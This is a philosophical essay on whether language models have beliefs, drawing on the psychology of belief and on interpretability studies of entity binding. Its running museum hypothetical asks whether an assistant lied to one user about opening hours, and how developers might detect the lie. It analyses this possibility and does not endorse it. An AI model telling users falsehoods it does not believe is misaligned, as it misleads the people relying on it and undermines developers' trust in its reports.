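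Congdon also objects that a language model's quasi-beliefs are too unstable. They reverse as soon as a user tells the model to play a villain, which suggests to him that they are predictions about the text and not psychological states. He prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer". But predictions also have content, so this vocabulary still needs a psychosemantics. The villain example does show that one log should not cover every conversation. In his earlier paper, Chalmers similarly takes a model's answers to suggest a belief when they are stable. When they vary with the prompt, he suggests that the model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief.

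Congdon's remaining complaint is that we will eventually have to decide whether a language model has quasi-beliefs or real ones. Neutrality can't meet that demand, because it postpones the decision. This doesn't hinder a developer who wants to know why the assistant gave Joel the wrong hours. It is less satisfactory for anyone who thinks that real beliefs and desires would give a machine a claim to moral consideration, because they need to distinguish those states from ones like a thermostat's goals, which give it no such claim.

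### The neutral verdict on the museum

A neutral theorist would look for states in the network that carry information about the museum's hours and affect what the assistant writes about them. But those states may carry information only about text. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the objection that a system whose only inputs are strings of words can't understand anything about the outside world. A similar question arises about how far beyond the frog's eye the content of its snap signal lies. Chalmers finds the question difficult for language models, but he thinks they can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language and arguably inherit meanings from the people whose words they use.

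Suppose the theorist finds a state that occurred during training mainly when the text described a place as closed on Mondays. Suppose also that this state, combined with one for the museum, led to both the Tuesday visit and the warning about the café. Information, learned function and use would then all favour the same content. The log for Marta's conversation would record that the assistant represented the museum as closed on Mondays and used this in planning. If no such state was active when Joel asked, his log would either have no such entry or record that the assistant represented the museum as open.

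The theorist would give no verdict on whether the assistant believed anything in either conversation. Developers could still use the logs. If the assistant represented the museum as closed while it told Joel the opposite, they would need to know more before they accused it of lying. The state might have been guiding the assistant's other plans, or the assistant might only have been representing a claim that it then rejected, and a theory of content alone can't settle which.

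## Refinement: keeping belief and correcting it

Researchers need to know what believing a claim adds to having it in mind to find out whether the assistant accepted that the museum was closed or was only representing the claim. Refiners think psychologists have already learned a good deal about this difference by using the concept of belief. Moore recommends using the everyday account of the mind as a working model and changing it whenever the evidence requires. He starts with the everyday account partly because cognitive scientists have agreed on few replacements for its concepts.

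Porot and Mandelbaum argue that the revision is well under way, even in fields that once avoided talk of mental states. In three leading journals of animal psychology, mentalistic words in article titles caught up with behavioural ones around 2000 and have never fallen behind since. Experiments on how people acquire, store and change beliefs are better evidence than these word counts, which show only that scientists use such words. Some of the experimental findings conflict with what most of us would say about believing.

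### Believing before judging

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert defended the Spinozan model of belief, on which people automatically believe a statement when they understand it, and rejecting it takes further effort. Most people would say that we first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it, which psychologists call the Cartesian model, after Descartes. If the Spinozan model is right, people who are distracted before they can reject a statement should go on believing it, even if they would otherwise have rejected it.

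In Gilbert's experiments, people read statements and learned whether each was true or false, sometimes while distracted by a second task. Porot and Mandelbaum give the example of someone who reads that corn is Angola's second major export and learns that this is false. If she is distracted, she is likely to remember it later as true. But if she reads a similar statement about coal and Guyana and learns that it is true, distraction does not lead her to remember it as false. If distraction simply damaged memory, we would expect mistakes in both directions.

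The distracted readers may have stored the sentence without believing it. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that people reason from such information as they do from their other beliefs. But later experiments suggest that the effect has limits. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov reported in 2005 that it disappeared for statements that were informative when false. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann found in 2009 that people with relevant knowledge could reject false statements even while distracted. Angola's exports are therefore a favourable case for the Spinozan model, since most people know nothing about them.

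People are also more likely to judge a sentence true if they have seen it before, even if it was labeled "false" at the time. This fits the Spinozan model, but people may be mistaking familiarity for truth. If so, they need not have believed the sentence when they first read it.

Even a limited version of the model would change the everyday notion of belief. We tend to assume that someone with no evidence either way will withhold judgement. If Gilbert is right about unfamiliar subjects, withholding judgement takes effort, and tired or busy people will believe things without being given a reason to.

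### Separate stores

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Quine had popularised the view that a person's beliefs form a single connected web, in which a change to one can affect any other. It is hard to see how Lewis could have held all three beliefs at once if they belonged to such a web.

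Porot and Mandelbaum conclude that memory is fragmented, with beliefs held in separate stores. On their account, each store is internally consistent, and the situation determines which one is active. The same belief can be in two stores, and a person can miss an obvious conclusion because its premises are in different stores.

Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's roads are in India, and later asked them again. The average of a person's answers tended to be closer to the truth than any single answer, and a longer gap between answers made the average more accurate. Averaging helps when errors are partly independent, as they are across different people's guesses. The participants' first guesses tended to be better than their later ones, so they had not looked anything up in the meantime. They seem to have drawn on different information each time.

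Studies of rats show a similar dependence on context. In a circular cage, a rat learns that a light comes before a shock. In a rectangular cage, experimenters then show it the light without the shock until it stops reacting. Back in the circular cage, it sometimes reacts to the light again, although it has learned nothing new there. This is weaker evidence about belief, because the rat may have only an association between light and shock.

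Some apparent contradictions are poor evidence for fragmentation. Moore cites a study by Tversky and colleagues about road safety in Israel, where about 600 people died in accidents each year. One programme would reduce the number to 570 for $12 million, and another would reduce it to 500 for $55 million. Of the people who saw all these figures, 67 per cent preferred the more expensive programme. A second group did not see that programme's cost and had to name the price that would make the two equally good. In that group, 96 per cent named less than $55 million, which implies that they would prefer the cheaper programme if the other cost $55 million. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti takes this to show that individuals have contradictory beliefs about what the minister should do. But the conflicting answers came from different people, so the study shows more directly that how we ask for a preference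 affects the answer.

If memory is fragmented, there may be no single answer to what someone believes. Lewis may have believed one thing about the railway when he thought about the street and another when he thought about compass directions. The danger is that psychologists can explain any inconsistency by adding another store. The idea is most useful when they can predict which store a situation will activate, as they can with the rat's two cages.

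### Beliefs that people identify with

Porot and Mandelbaum accept that people often revise beliefs roughly in line with probability theory, at least when they don't much care about the answer. But they think a "psychological immune system" protects the beliefs that make up people's self-image, such as the belief that they are good or intelligent. In a study by McHoskey, people who already believed in a conspiracy to kill John F. Kennedy tended to become more confident after seeing evidence for and against it. Bail and colleagues paid Republican Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that shared left-leaning posts. These users' views moved to the right compared with those of Republicans who did not follow it.

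Becoming more confident after seeing mixed evidence can be rational. A person may have good reason to distrust one side's sources, and some theorists have described cases in which an ideal reasoner would also become more confident.

Zanna and Cooper's experiment gives more direct evidence that discomfort can change people's minds. They gave male students a pill containing only powdered milk and told each one that it would make him tense, relax him or have no side effects. The students then wrote essays, against their own beliefs, opposing controversial speakers on campus. Those who had written voluntarily often moved towards the view in their essay, as if to justify having written it. But if they thought the pill was making them tense, they rarely changed their minds. They could blame the pill for their unease, so they had less need to justify the essay.

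In this experiment, the students' opinions about campus speakers depended on what they believed about a pill. They learned nothing new about the speakers, although we usually look for a new reason when someone changes their mind. If Porot and Mandelbaum are right, an account of belief has to cover how much a person's self-image depends on the belief, as well as what evidence they have.

### Separating belief from the drug

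Bingel and colleagues studied remifentanil, a painkiller that Porot and Mandelbaum describe as twice as potent as fentanyl. Participants' belief that they were receiving the drug doubled the relief they got from it. When they believed they were not receiving it, it had no effect on their pain, even though the researchers were still giving it to them.

The nicotine experiment by Gu and colleagues also measured brain activity. Smokers who wrongly believed that their cigarettes contained nicotine showed the same activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, as those who rightly believed it. Those who smoked nicotine without believing it showed less. This helps to answer the suspicion that the participants merely reported what they thought the researchers expected, since they are unlikely to have produced this pattern of brain activity to please anyone.

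Porot and Mandelbaum infer that beliefs are real causes and not just a convenient way of describing behaviour. This assumes that the cause, an expectation of relief, was a belief. It was plausibly just a belief about the near future, and the researchers changed it by telling people something, which is an ordinary way of changing what someone believes. The results extend the role of belief beyond the deliberate actions we usually explain by it, because nobody decides how much a painkiller will help.

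### One state or several

Psychologists now divide memory into working memory, long-term memory and several other systems, and Porot and Mandelbaum accept that belief may divide in the same way. The most modest proposal separates belief from credence, or degree of belief. Many models of reasoning use only credences, and if credences could explain everything that plain belief explains, psychologists would not need plain belief as a separate state. But people cannot do all the computation that exact probability calculations would require, so these models need shortcuts, such as considering only a small sample of the possibilities.

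Neil Van Leeuwen proposes separating factual belief from religious credence, by which he means an attitude, not a number from 0 to 1. He argues that religious credence resembles imagining something or assuming it for the sake of argument, because it guides behaviour only in certain settings and does not respond to evidence as factual belief does. Among the Vezo of Madagascar, for example, people who had just heard about a burial in an ancestral tomb spoke as if the dead person's mind had survived, while those who had heard about a death from malaria in a hospital did not. The Itza Maya say that humans sometimes turn into animals, but do not worry that eating meat might be cannibalism.

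Porot and Mandelbaum reply that ordinary factual beliefs also depend on context and resist evidence. If memory is fragmented, most beliefs will depend on context. Many people's beliefs about whether humans are warming the climate resist evidence, even though the question is factual.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler distinguishes belief from "alief", an innate or habitual tendency to respond to how something appears. Paul Rozin and colleagues offered people fudge shaped like dog faeces. The participants knew it was fudge but were still reluctant to eat it. According to Gendler, they believed it was fudge, but their alief made them hesitate.

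Someone who wants to keep belief as a single state can reply that other factors are masking its effects. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break when dropped. Similarly, a person may fully believe that the fudge is harmless, while disgust stops her from acting on that belief. This reply is convincing if researchers can detect the masking factor separately, for instance by measuring disgust. But if they assume that something is masking the belief whenever its usual effects are missing, no result could count against their view.

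Moore questions whether anyone has yet clearly separated belief from the states that supposedly differ from it. In 1978 Stich distinguished beliefs, which combine freely with one another, from isolated states such as a speaker's unstated knowledge of grammar. Moore argues that integration is a matter of degree, and that automatic attitudes are more responsive to reasons than this division suggests. Briñol and colleagues had people read either strong arguments for hiring more black academics, such as that it would improve teaching without raising fees, or weak ones, such as that it would follow a national trend. Those who read the strong arguments then showed more positive automatic responses to dark-skinned faces.

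Considered beliefs can also fail to respond to evidence. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and were given false feedback on how well they had done. The researchers later explained that the feedback had nothing to do with performance, but people who had received good scores still rated themselves more highly than the others did.

This overlap makes it harder to divide belief into kinds by how well states combine with other states and respond to reasons. But cats and dogs overlap in weight and are still different animals, so the overlap doesn't show that there is only one kind of state, which Moore accepts.

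### Jenson's case for dropping belief

In *The Belief Illusion*, Jenson (2015) argues that the concept of belief has no place in cognitive science, although ordinary people can go on using it. His argument depends on how scientists establish that something exists. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The methods relied on phenomena as different as the random motion of particles, radioactive decay and electrochemistry, yet gave practically the same answer. This agreement would have been an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

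Jenson calls a posit fragile if independent, apparently reliable ways of detecting it give very different results and nobody can explain the differences away. His example is phlogiston, which burning was supposed to release. If it did, things should lose mass when they burn. Wood did, but metals gained mass. Jenson thinks we should conclude that a posit does not exist if it is fragile enough.

We can try to detect a belief by asking people or by watching what they do. In an implicit association test, participants use two keys to sort faces and words as quickly as they can. Most are slower when black faces share a key with good words than when white faces do. In a review by Lane and colleagues, the average preference for white over black people was 0.80 standard deviations on such tests but 0.31 when people reported their own preferences. Jenson thinks the two methods indicate conflicting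 beliefs.

Jenson's other examples vary in strength, and one of the weaker ones comes from Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair on the right and explained their choice by its colour or texture. Jenson thinks their words expressed a belief that the stockings differed, while their behaviour suggested that they did not believe this. But people who thought the stockings differed might also favour the right-hand pair, so the choice is weak evidence of what they believed.

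Moore replies that a state can be a belief without having every effect typical of beliefs. The tests may therefore have found atypical beliefs, or the methods might disagree because one of them is inaccurate. Conflicting results therefore don't show that there are no beliefs. Allowing atypical beliefs also makes belief a very flexible category, and Moore accepts that it might combine states that scientists should treat separately.

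Jenson suggests replacing belief with "automatic" and "control" representations. He imagines Sarah, a professor and civil rights activist who, as an admissions officer, turns away a disproportionate number of applicants with typically African American names. If automatic representations have more influence when people are tired, her decisions should be more biased at the end of the day. We would not expect this if we knew only that she has contradictory beliefs. A defender of fragmented belief could make the same prediction, but only by adding an account of when each set of beliefs guides her decisions.

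### Refining a concept or abandoning it

Moore proposes testing a category by asking whether it is useful to distinguish things of that kind from everything else. Phlogiston is not useful in any field, but other categories can be useful in some fields and not in others. Botanists do not use the cook's category of nuts, because peanuts are legumes and pistachios are drupes, but the category is still useful for planning a party.

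Innateness is a closer comparison. People tend to call a trait innate if it develops regardless of the environment, or if every normal member of a species has it. Traits often have one of these properties without the other. Some birds learn their species' typical song from other birds, while a genetic disease may develop in any environment but affect few people. Someone who hears that a trait is innate can therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion. Some biologists use the narrower concept of environmental canalisation, which is how consistently a trait develops across different environments. Calling this "innateness" would keep the word but not the concept. Immunologists still find it useful to distinguish innate immune responses from those that develop after exposure to a particular germ.

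These examples suggest, as a rough rule, that scientists have refined a concept if the new version covers most of the old cases and still supports reliable conclusions about them, and have abandoned it if they keep little more than the name.

Jenson uses a stricter test from the philosopher Edouard Machery. A broad category passes only if some generalisations hold across it besides those used to identify its members. Jenson thinks "tree" fails this test. No biological group contains all and only the trees, and botanists can say more by distinguishing flowering plants from plants such as conifers. He expects belief to fail for the same reason.

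Porot and Mandelbaum's findings are the best answer to this. If people acquire, store and change all their beliefs in the ways described above, belief supports generalisations that do not follow from its definition. The evidence so far is uneven. Studies show that automatic attitudes respond to logic and argument, as other beliefs do. But Gilbert's experiments concern what people remember about statements, and the placebo studies concern what researchers have just told participants, so neither shows that automatic attitudes follow the same laws.

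Moore also defends the broad concept by describing how developmental psychologists use it. Onishi and Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a person putting a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. The toy then moved to a yellow box while she was away. The infants appeared to expect her to look in the green box, and many psychologists say the infants "attributed" a false belief to her. Moore argues that this means the infants believed that she believed the toy was in the green box. Psychologists avoid saying so because it might suggest that the infants could put it into words. In a related experiment by Clements and Perner, 90 per cent of children over two years and eleven months looked towards the right place, but only 45 per cent named it.

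The broad concept of belief lets psychologists explain what the infants expect before they know which narrower kind of state is responsible. Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing some such infant results. If these results prove unreliable, Moore's example will be much weaker, but the placebo studies will still give scientists a reason to use the concept.

### Grading a machine's beliefs

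If human beliefs vary as much as these studies suggest, a machine need not fit a single perfect pattern to have something like them. A refiner will replace the question of whether it believes something with several questions that can have intermediate answers:

- Responsiveness to evidence: does the state change when the system receives good evidence, and less when the evidence is poor?
- Guidance of action: does it affect what the system does as well as what it says?
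- Stability: does it survive rewording, changes of topic and the passage of time?
- Integration: does it combine with other states to produce new conclusions?

Lewis's belief about the railway guided him well but was poorly integrated with his belief about the street. A conspiracy theorist's belief may be very stable yet barely respond to evidence. A low score on one scale therefore doesn't show that a machine has no beliefs. Credence would add another scale, though it is hard to measure in a language model.

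Shevlin (2026) gives a version of this position in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. He compares it with the view that language models are mindless machines, whose behaviour we can explain without mentioning mental states because they only predict the next word. He replies that we can describe most complex systems at several levels, as the neuroscientist David Marr pointed out. For example, we can explain how people detect temperature by saying what the system is for, how it compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or which nerves carry those signals. None of these descriptions makes the others redundant. Similarly, a complete account of the arithmetic in a language model would not by itself show that the model has no beliefs.

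Shevlin grants that some mental concepts depend on particular mechanisms. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery but can still solve problems about rotated objects. We say they do it without imagery rather than with another kind of imagery. Nausea probably also requires a specific mechanism. Shevlin thinks belief depends less on mechanism because we often attribute it from stable patterns of behaviour, though a follower of Fodor would disagree.

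Another view treats language models as mere roleplayers and interprets their statements like those of a character in a play. This works well for some of their claims about themselves. For example, when Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its offices, Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But a character in a play is performed by an actor, whose real beliefs and intentions explain the performance. Someone who denies that the model has beliefs or intentions needs another explanation for how it keeps up a consistent role while taking in new information and working with others.

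Shevlin therefore suggests that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He proposes describing their beliefs along several dimensions, including responsiveness to evidence, use in inference and emotional weight. A model may have beliefs about almost any subject and combine them in reasoning, yet lose what it learned from a user when the conversation ends and feel nothing when it gives up a belief. Shevlin presents these claims as conditional because he sets aside whether the models are conscious and what gives their states content.

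One can object that this settles the matter by definition. If people already describe language models as believing things, and we then look for a kind of belief that humans and models share, models will unsurprisingly qualify. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether computers can think to asking whether submarines can swim. The answer depends on how we use the word "swim", and we learn nothing about submarines from it. Shevlin largely accepts the comparison where the aim is to understand what AI systems can do. But he thinks the words still matter, because users want to know whether a chatbot understands them, and courts may one day have to decide whether it deceived someone.

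Shevlin also defends the wider concept by comparing it with vision. The light-sensitive cells of vertebrates and insects have opposite electrical responses to light, so a biologist who studies animal vision in general needs a broader account than one who studies only vertebrates. He argues that a similarly broad account of belief need not include chess computers, because their states concern only the game and combine only within it, whereas a language model's states range over nearly everything people write about.

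The comparison with vision is weaker than it could be because biologists can say what different kinds of eyes do for the animals that have them, but we don't yet know what human beliefs and the corresponding states of language models have in common. Shevlin accepts that the search for a shared kind of belief may fail. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers that models have beliefs simply from a broader definition. It is weaker if researchers choose the scales before measuring how models perform. They could also apply Machery's test to the results. A shared category will be useful if the same laws of acquisition and change hold in people and models. If people and models share only the scores that defined the category, little would be lost by giving their states different names.

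### The refined verdict on the museum

In Marta's conversation, the state that represents the museum as closed on Mondays apparently does well on guidance of action and integration. We don't know how well it responds to evidence. Marta could test this by mentioning a friend's vague memory that the museum opens on Mondays and, in a fresh copy of the conversation, providing an official notice that it does. If the state responds well to evidence, the notice should make more difference than the memory. Joel's answer shows that the state is not stable across conversations. A refiner would say that the assistant had something close to a belief while planning Marta's trip, but that the model has no settled belief about the museum's hours.

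People with fragmented beliefs can notice a conflict and correct it, as Lewis did. The assistant can't compare what it told Marta with what it tells Joel unless its developers give it a memory that covers both conversations. What it believed in Marta's conversation is therefore weak evidence that it lied to Joel. The rest of Joel's conversation would provide better evidence. If the assistant told him that the museum was open on Mondays but kept steering him toward visiting on another day for no other apparent reason, its developers would have reason to suspect that it did not believe what it said.

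## Whether neural networks contain sentence-like states

On the reductionist account, Marta's assistant believed that the museum is closed on Mondays only if an inner sentence with that content caused what it wrote. The dispute over whether a neural network could contain inner sentences began long before there were chatbots.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn challenged connectionists, who try to explain thought with networks of simple units, to say why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain why thought is systematic in this way, they don't have an adequate theory of how the mind is organised. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they don't have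 an alternative to the language-of-thought hypothesis.

Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical system as one whose complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and whose processes respond to that structure. The content of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Their example is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A classical machine can make all such inferences with one rule, writing P whenever "P and Q" appears on its tape. In a simple network, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels are there for our benefit, and the network would run the same way without them. No part of the "A and B" node means A. The network's designer could include this link but leave out the one from "C and D" to "C", so the network would make the first inference but not the second.

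Connectionists often replied that their representations did have parts, because they were patterns spread over many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that the parts must have content of their own, which single units in such a pattern usually lack.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network can implement a classical symbol system, much as transistors do in an ordinary computer. They thought a network model would then describe the hardware, and psychology would still be about symbols. Such a network would not provide a rival to Fodor's theory, but it would support the case for machine belief, because it would have the inner sentences that a reductionist requires.

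To escape the dilemma, a connectionist needs a network that has no classical parts but whose design explains why it is systematic. Building a network that handles both sentences about John and the girl isn't enough, since one could also build a network that handles only one. One idea was to blend the vectors for John, loving and the girl into a single vector. Each could be recovered from the blend, but none would be present as a separate piece, and the network would operate on the blend as a whole. Theorists proposed several models to meet this challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

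The question is hard partly because it is unclear what counts as a part of a representation. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a complex representation to literally contain its parts, but they allowed any physical relation to encode that structure if the system used it consistently. A defender of the language of thought can therefore count some blended representations as another way of encoding sentences. A network that was systematic without using inner sentences would weaken Fodor's case that people have them.

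### Tests of recombination

It is hard to tell from a language model's behaviour whether it is recombining parts or remembering something similar, because its training text contains almost every construction. Researchers therefore train networks on artificial data that leave out certain combinations, then test them on those combinations. Millière and Buckner distinguish lexical from structural generalisation. In a lexical test, a network trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" is only ever the subject has to interpret it as the object. In a structural test, the form of the sentence is new. For example, the network might have to interpret "the cup on the table in the room beside the kitchen", which has three nested prepositional phrases, after training on examples with at most two.

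In 2022, Yao and Koller found that standard networks were almost perfect at the lexical tests but failed the structural ones almost completely. This seemed to support Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the networks appeared to have learned about words without learning rules for combining them. According to Millière and Buckner, later work traced some of the failures to the tests. The tests required answers in a notation that happened to link certain structures to certain positions, and the networks had learned this link. When researchers removed such accidental patterns from the training data without changing any meanings, the networks did much better.

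In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own rules and only a few examples. In one language, "dax" might mean a red dot and "fep" might mean "three times", so the network would have to work out that "dax fep" means three red dots. Because each language was new, the network couldn't succeed by remembering earlier ones. It matched people's accuracy on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations and on more repetitions than its training had included, and that its success depended on which label went with which meaning.

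Whether this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends partly on what one expects of people. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed people's lapses on limited resources. Few of us can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", for example, although it is grammatical. Someone who excuses people this way can't treat every error by a network as proof that it has no rules. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) make the same point about language models, whose errors may not show a lack of competence, just as their successes don't prove competence.

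Since the failures of 2022, large language models have come to appear proficient at understanding and producing new sentences with complicated structure. But nobody controlled their training text in the way these tests require, so their fluency doesn't show how they do it. Even flawless behaviour would leave the dilemma open, because it wouldn't show whether the network had classical parts.

### Binding by adding vectors

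Suppose a language model is given a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To identify where Bob lives, the model has to bind each person to the right country, because registering only which people and countries were mentioned would not be enough. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) investigates how models in the LLaMA and Pythia families do this.

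These models are transformers, the kind of network behind almost all current language models. A transformer has a vector of activations for each word and updates it over a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model adds a tag, which is itself a vector, to the vector for each name and each country. Words that belong together get matching tags. In their notation, the activation for a name e in pair k is

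Γ(e, k) = f(e) + b(k),

where f(e) depends only on the name and b(k) only on the pair. The following example uses vectors of four numbers.

| Word | Vector for the word | Tag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 1, 0) |
| France | (2, 5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 5, 1, 0) |
| Bob | (1, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 3, 0, 1) |
| Thailand | (5, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (5, 2, 0, 1) |

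When someone asks which city Bob lives in, the model compares Bob's tag with the tag on each country. It can, for example, multiply the corresponding numbers in the two tags and add the results. The total is 0 for France and 1 for Thailand, so the model selects Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

The difference between the two tags is (0, 0, −1, 1). If a researcher adds this to the vector for France and subtracts it from the vector for Thailand, France becomes (2, 5, 0, 1) and Thailand becomes (5, 2, 1, 0). Bob's tag now matches France's, so the model should answer "Paris". If the researcher also swaps the tags on the two names, this restores the original pairs.

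Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the tags don't have slots to themselves, so Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between tags by averaging over many texts. They then made these exchanges in a LLaMA model. Before any exchange, the model gave the original answers at least 99 per cent of the time. When they exchanged the tags on only the countries or only the names, this fell to 3 per cent or less. When they exchanged both, it returned to at least 97 per cent. Using random vectors of the same size instead had almost no effect.

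The tags also worked outside the task they came from. Tags estimated from texts about fruit gave 80 per cent accuracy on a task with three people and three countries, against 88 per cent for the task's own tags and 33 per cent for guessing. Tags from short biographies gave only 47 per cent. Larger models showed the pattern more clearly, though in one question-answering task the model used another mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt use "believes" only as shorthand and do not claim that a model has beliefs as people do.

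### Longer lists

In short texts like these, the tags in effect number the pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They found three ways the models retrieve an answer and used pairs of texts to tell them apart.

In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the model's activation at the end of the second text and inserted it at the same point in the first. If the activation encoded an instruction to look at the second pair, the model should answer "jam". If it encoded an instruction to look for Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it pointed directly to the word "pie", the answer should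 be "pie".

When the list had twenty pairs or groups, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of one model's answers, and many of its other answers came from neighbouring places in the list. The model relied more on the other two methods there. A formula combining all three methods matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, while position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

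A classical machine applies a rule as reliably to the tenth line as to the first. These neural networks instead combine several imperfect methods, each making up for some of the others' errors. This doesn't rule out sentence-like states, because people also remember the beginning and end of a list best. But the networks resemble a classical symbol system less closely than the results on two pairs suggested.

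### Tracing assignments

Following a chain of references is closer to reasoning than looking up one pair. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on programs of 17 lines. Each of the first 16 lines assigns a letter a value, either a digit or another letter, and the last line names a letter whose value the model must give. For example, the model might have to find the value of z from the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, mixed with irrelevant lines.

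The network learned this in three phases. It first learned that the answer is always a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to give a digit from the first or second line, which worked for 56 per cent of programs because long chains tended to start there. Finally, it learned to follow the chain and reached over 99.9 per cent accuracy.

To see how, the researchers ran each program again with a different starting digit, say 3 instead of 8. They inserted activations from this second run into the first, one place at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to 3. They found roughly this route:

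1. The activation at "8" in b = 8 carries the value.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads copy the value to the "b" in q = b.
3. Further heads copy it to the "q" in z = q. One of them also helps with the previous step, so the network doesn't have separate machinery for each link.
4. In the later layers, the value reaches the "z" in the question, and then the place where the network gives its answer.

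The researchers also swapped only the part of an activation that encodes a digit, which changed the answer as expected in 92 per cent of cases, or only the part that encodes a letter, which did so in 87 per cent.

The researchers withheld a tenth of the letter-digit combinations during training, and the network handled these about as well as the rest. After training on chains of up to four steps, it could follow chains of thirteen. But the route above can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found only a weak signal along the longer chains.

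The network also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still tended to take the digit from there without following the chain. This worked for programs of the usual length, but accuracy dropped sharply on much shorter or longer ones. One network can follow a rule in some cases and use a shortcut in others, so a test that covers only one kind of case will be misleading about how the network works.

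### Checking the six marks

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' six marks of a language of thought give a more exact way to judge these mechanisms.

Both studies found discrete constituents, at least approximately. Feng and Steinhardt could replace the activation for France and change the model's output about Alice without changing its output about Bob. But the tags are less sharply distinct than letters. Mixtures of two tags often work as tags too, and the model fails to distinguish tags that are too similar.

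The evidence only partly establishes role-filler independence. The tag is the same no matter which person it is attached to, and Alice's vector is the same in either pair. But in these texts people are always the residents and countries are always the places they live, so no word changes roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to networks that represent John-as-lover and John-as-loved by two unrelated features, because nothing would then connect the thought that John loves the girl with the thought that the girl loves John. The binding experiments can't rule out this kind of representation. The assignment network provides better evidence, because it has to match a letter on the left of one line with the same letter on the right of another.

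The evidence for predicate-argument structure is weaker. A shared tag links Alice to France but doesn't specify whether she lives there, was born there or dislikes the place. The same tags work equally well in tasks about fruit, so they can't mean "lives in". Something else must represent the relation, or the question must supply it. Nor has anyone shown that the tags can nest, which they would have to do to represent the thought that Bob doubts that Alice lives in France.

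Logical operators are untested here. The texts about capitals simply list facts, and the programs contain no "not", "or" or "if".

These studies provide some evidence of inferential promiscuity. The model reads "Thailand" and answers "Bangkok", so it combines the text with something it learned in training, and the assignment network draws conclusions through several steps. But each study involved one kind of question, and a promiscuous representation would also be available for planning, noticing contradictions and other uses that the network was not specifically trained for. When Wu and colleagues trained probes to read every letter's current value from a single place in their network, the best probe got 31 per cent of the assigned values right. The network apparently stores each value near the line that uses it, rather than in a general record available to other processes.

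Language models easily pass the test of abstract content, but this shows little because a word like "bottle" already leaves out the bottle's shape and colour. The experiments on human vision showed more because people started from a particular picture.

### From small networks to deployed models

Wu and colleagues' network has 37.8 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), while the largest model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied has 72 billion. Wu and colleagues also trained their network only on programs made of 26 letters, ten digits and a few signs. In early trials with simpler programs, networks relied on shortcuts, so the researchers designed the data to make most shortcuts fail. Ordinary text isn't designed this way, so a rough association may work nearly every time, and a model trained on such text may never need the rule.

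The results could also mislead in the other direction. Tags became more reliable as language models grew, so a large model may have structure that a small one lacks.

The binding studies avoid some of these problems because they used real language models, but their texts followed fixed patterns. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put irrelevant sentences between the pairs, the same mechanisms remained, but the balance between them changed. With about 10,000 words or word-pieces of filler, one model had almost no usable information about the positions of groups in the first half of the list, except the first group. Conversations with an assistant can easily be that long. Outside researchers also can't repeat these experiments on commercial models whose weights are secret.

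A more basic limitation for the museum example is that both studies concern what a network has just read. Tags might help explain the assistant's warning about the café, but its first statement about Mondays must have come from its weights, which these experiments did not examine.

### What would convince a reductionist

A defender of reduction would want to find the same parts reused in many different thoughts, in a model of the size that people actually use. The most useful experiment would use a relation that can run in either direction. Researchers could give the model a text in which John trusts Mary but Mary does not trust John, look for the vectors that represent John, Mary and the two roles, and then swap only the roles. If the model has sentence-like states, it should now answer, plan and draw conclusions as if Mary trusted John and he did not trust her. The same role vectors should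 also work for new people and inside a longer thought, such as that their manager thinks John trusts Mary. If researchers instead found one vector for John as the person who trusts and an unrelated one for John as the person trusted, Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection would apply to the model, even if it wrote well about trust.

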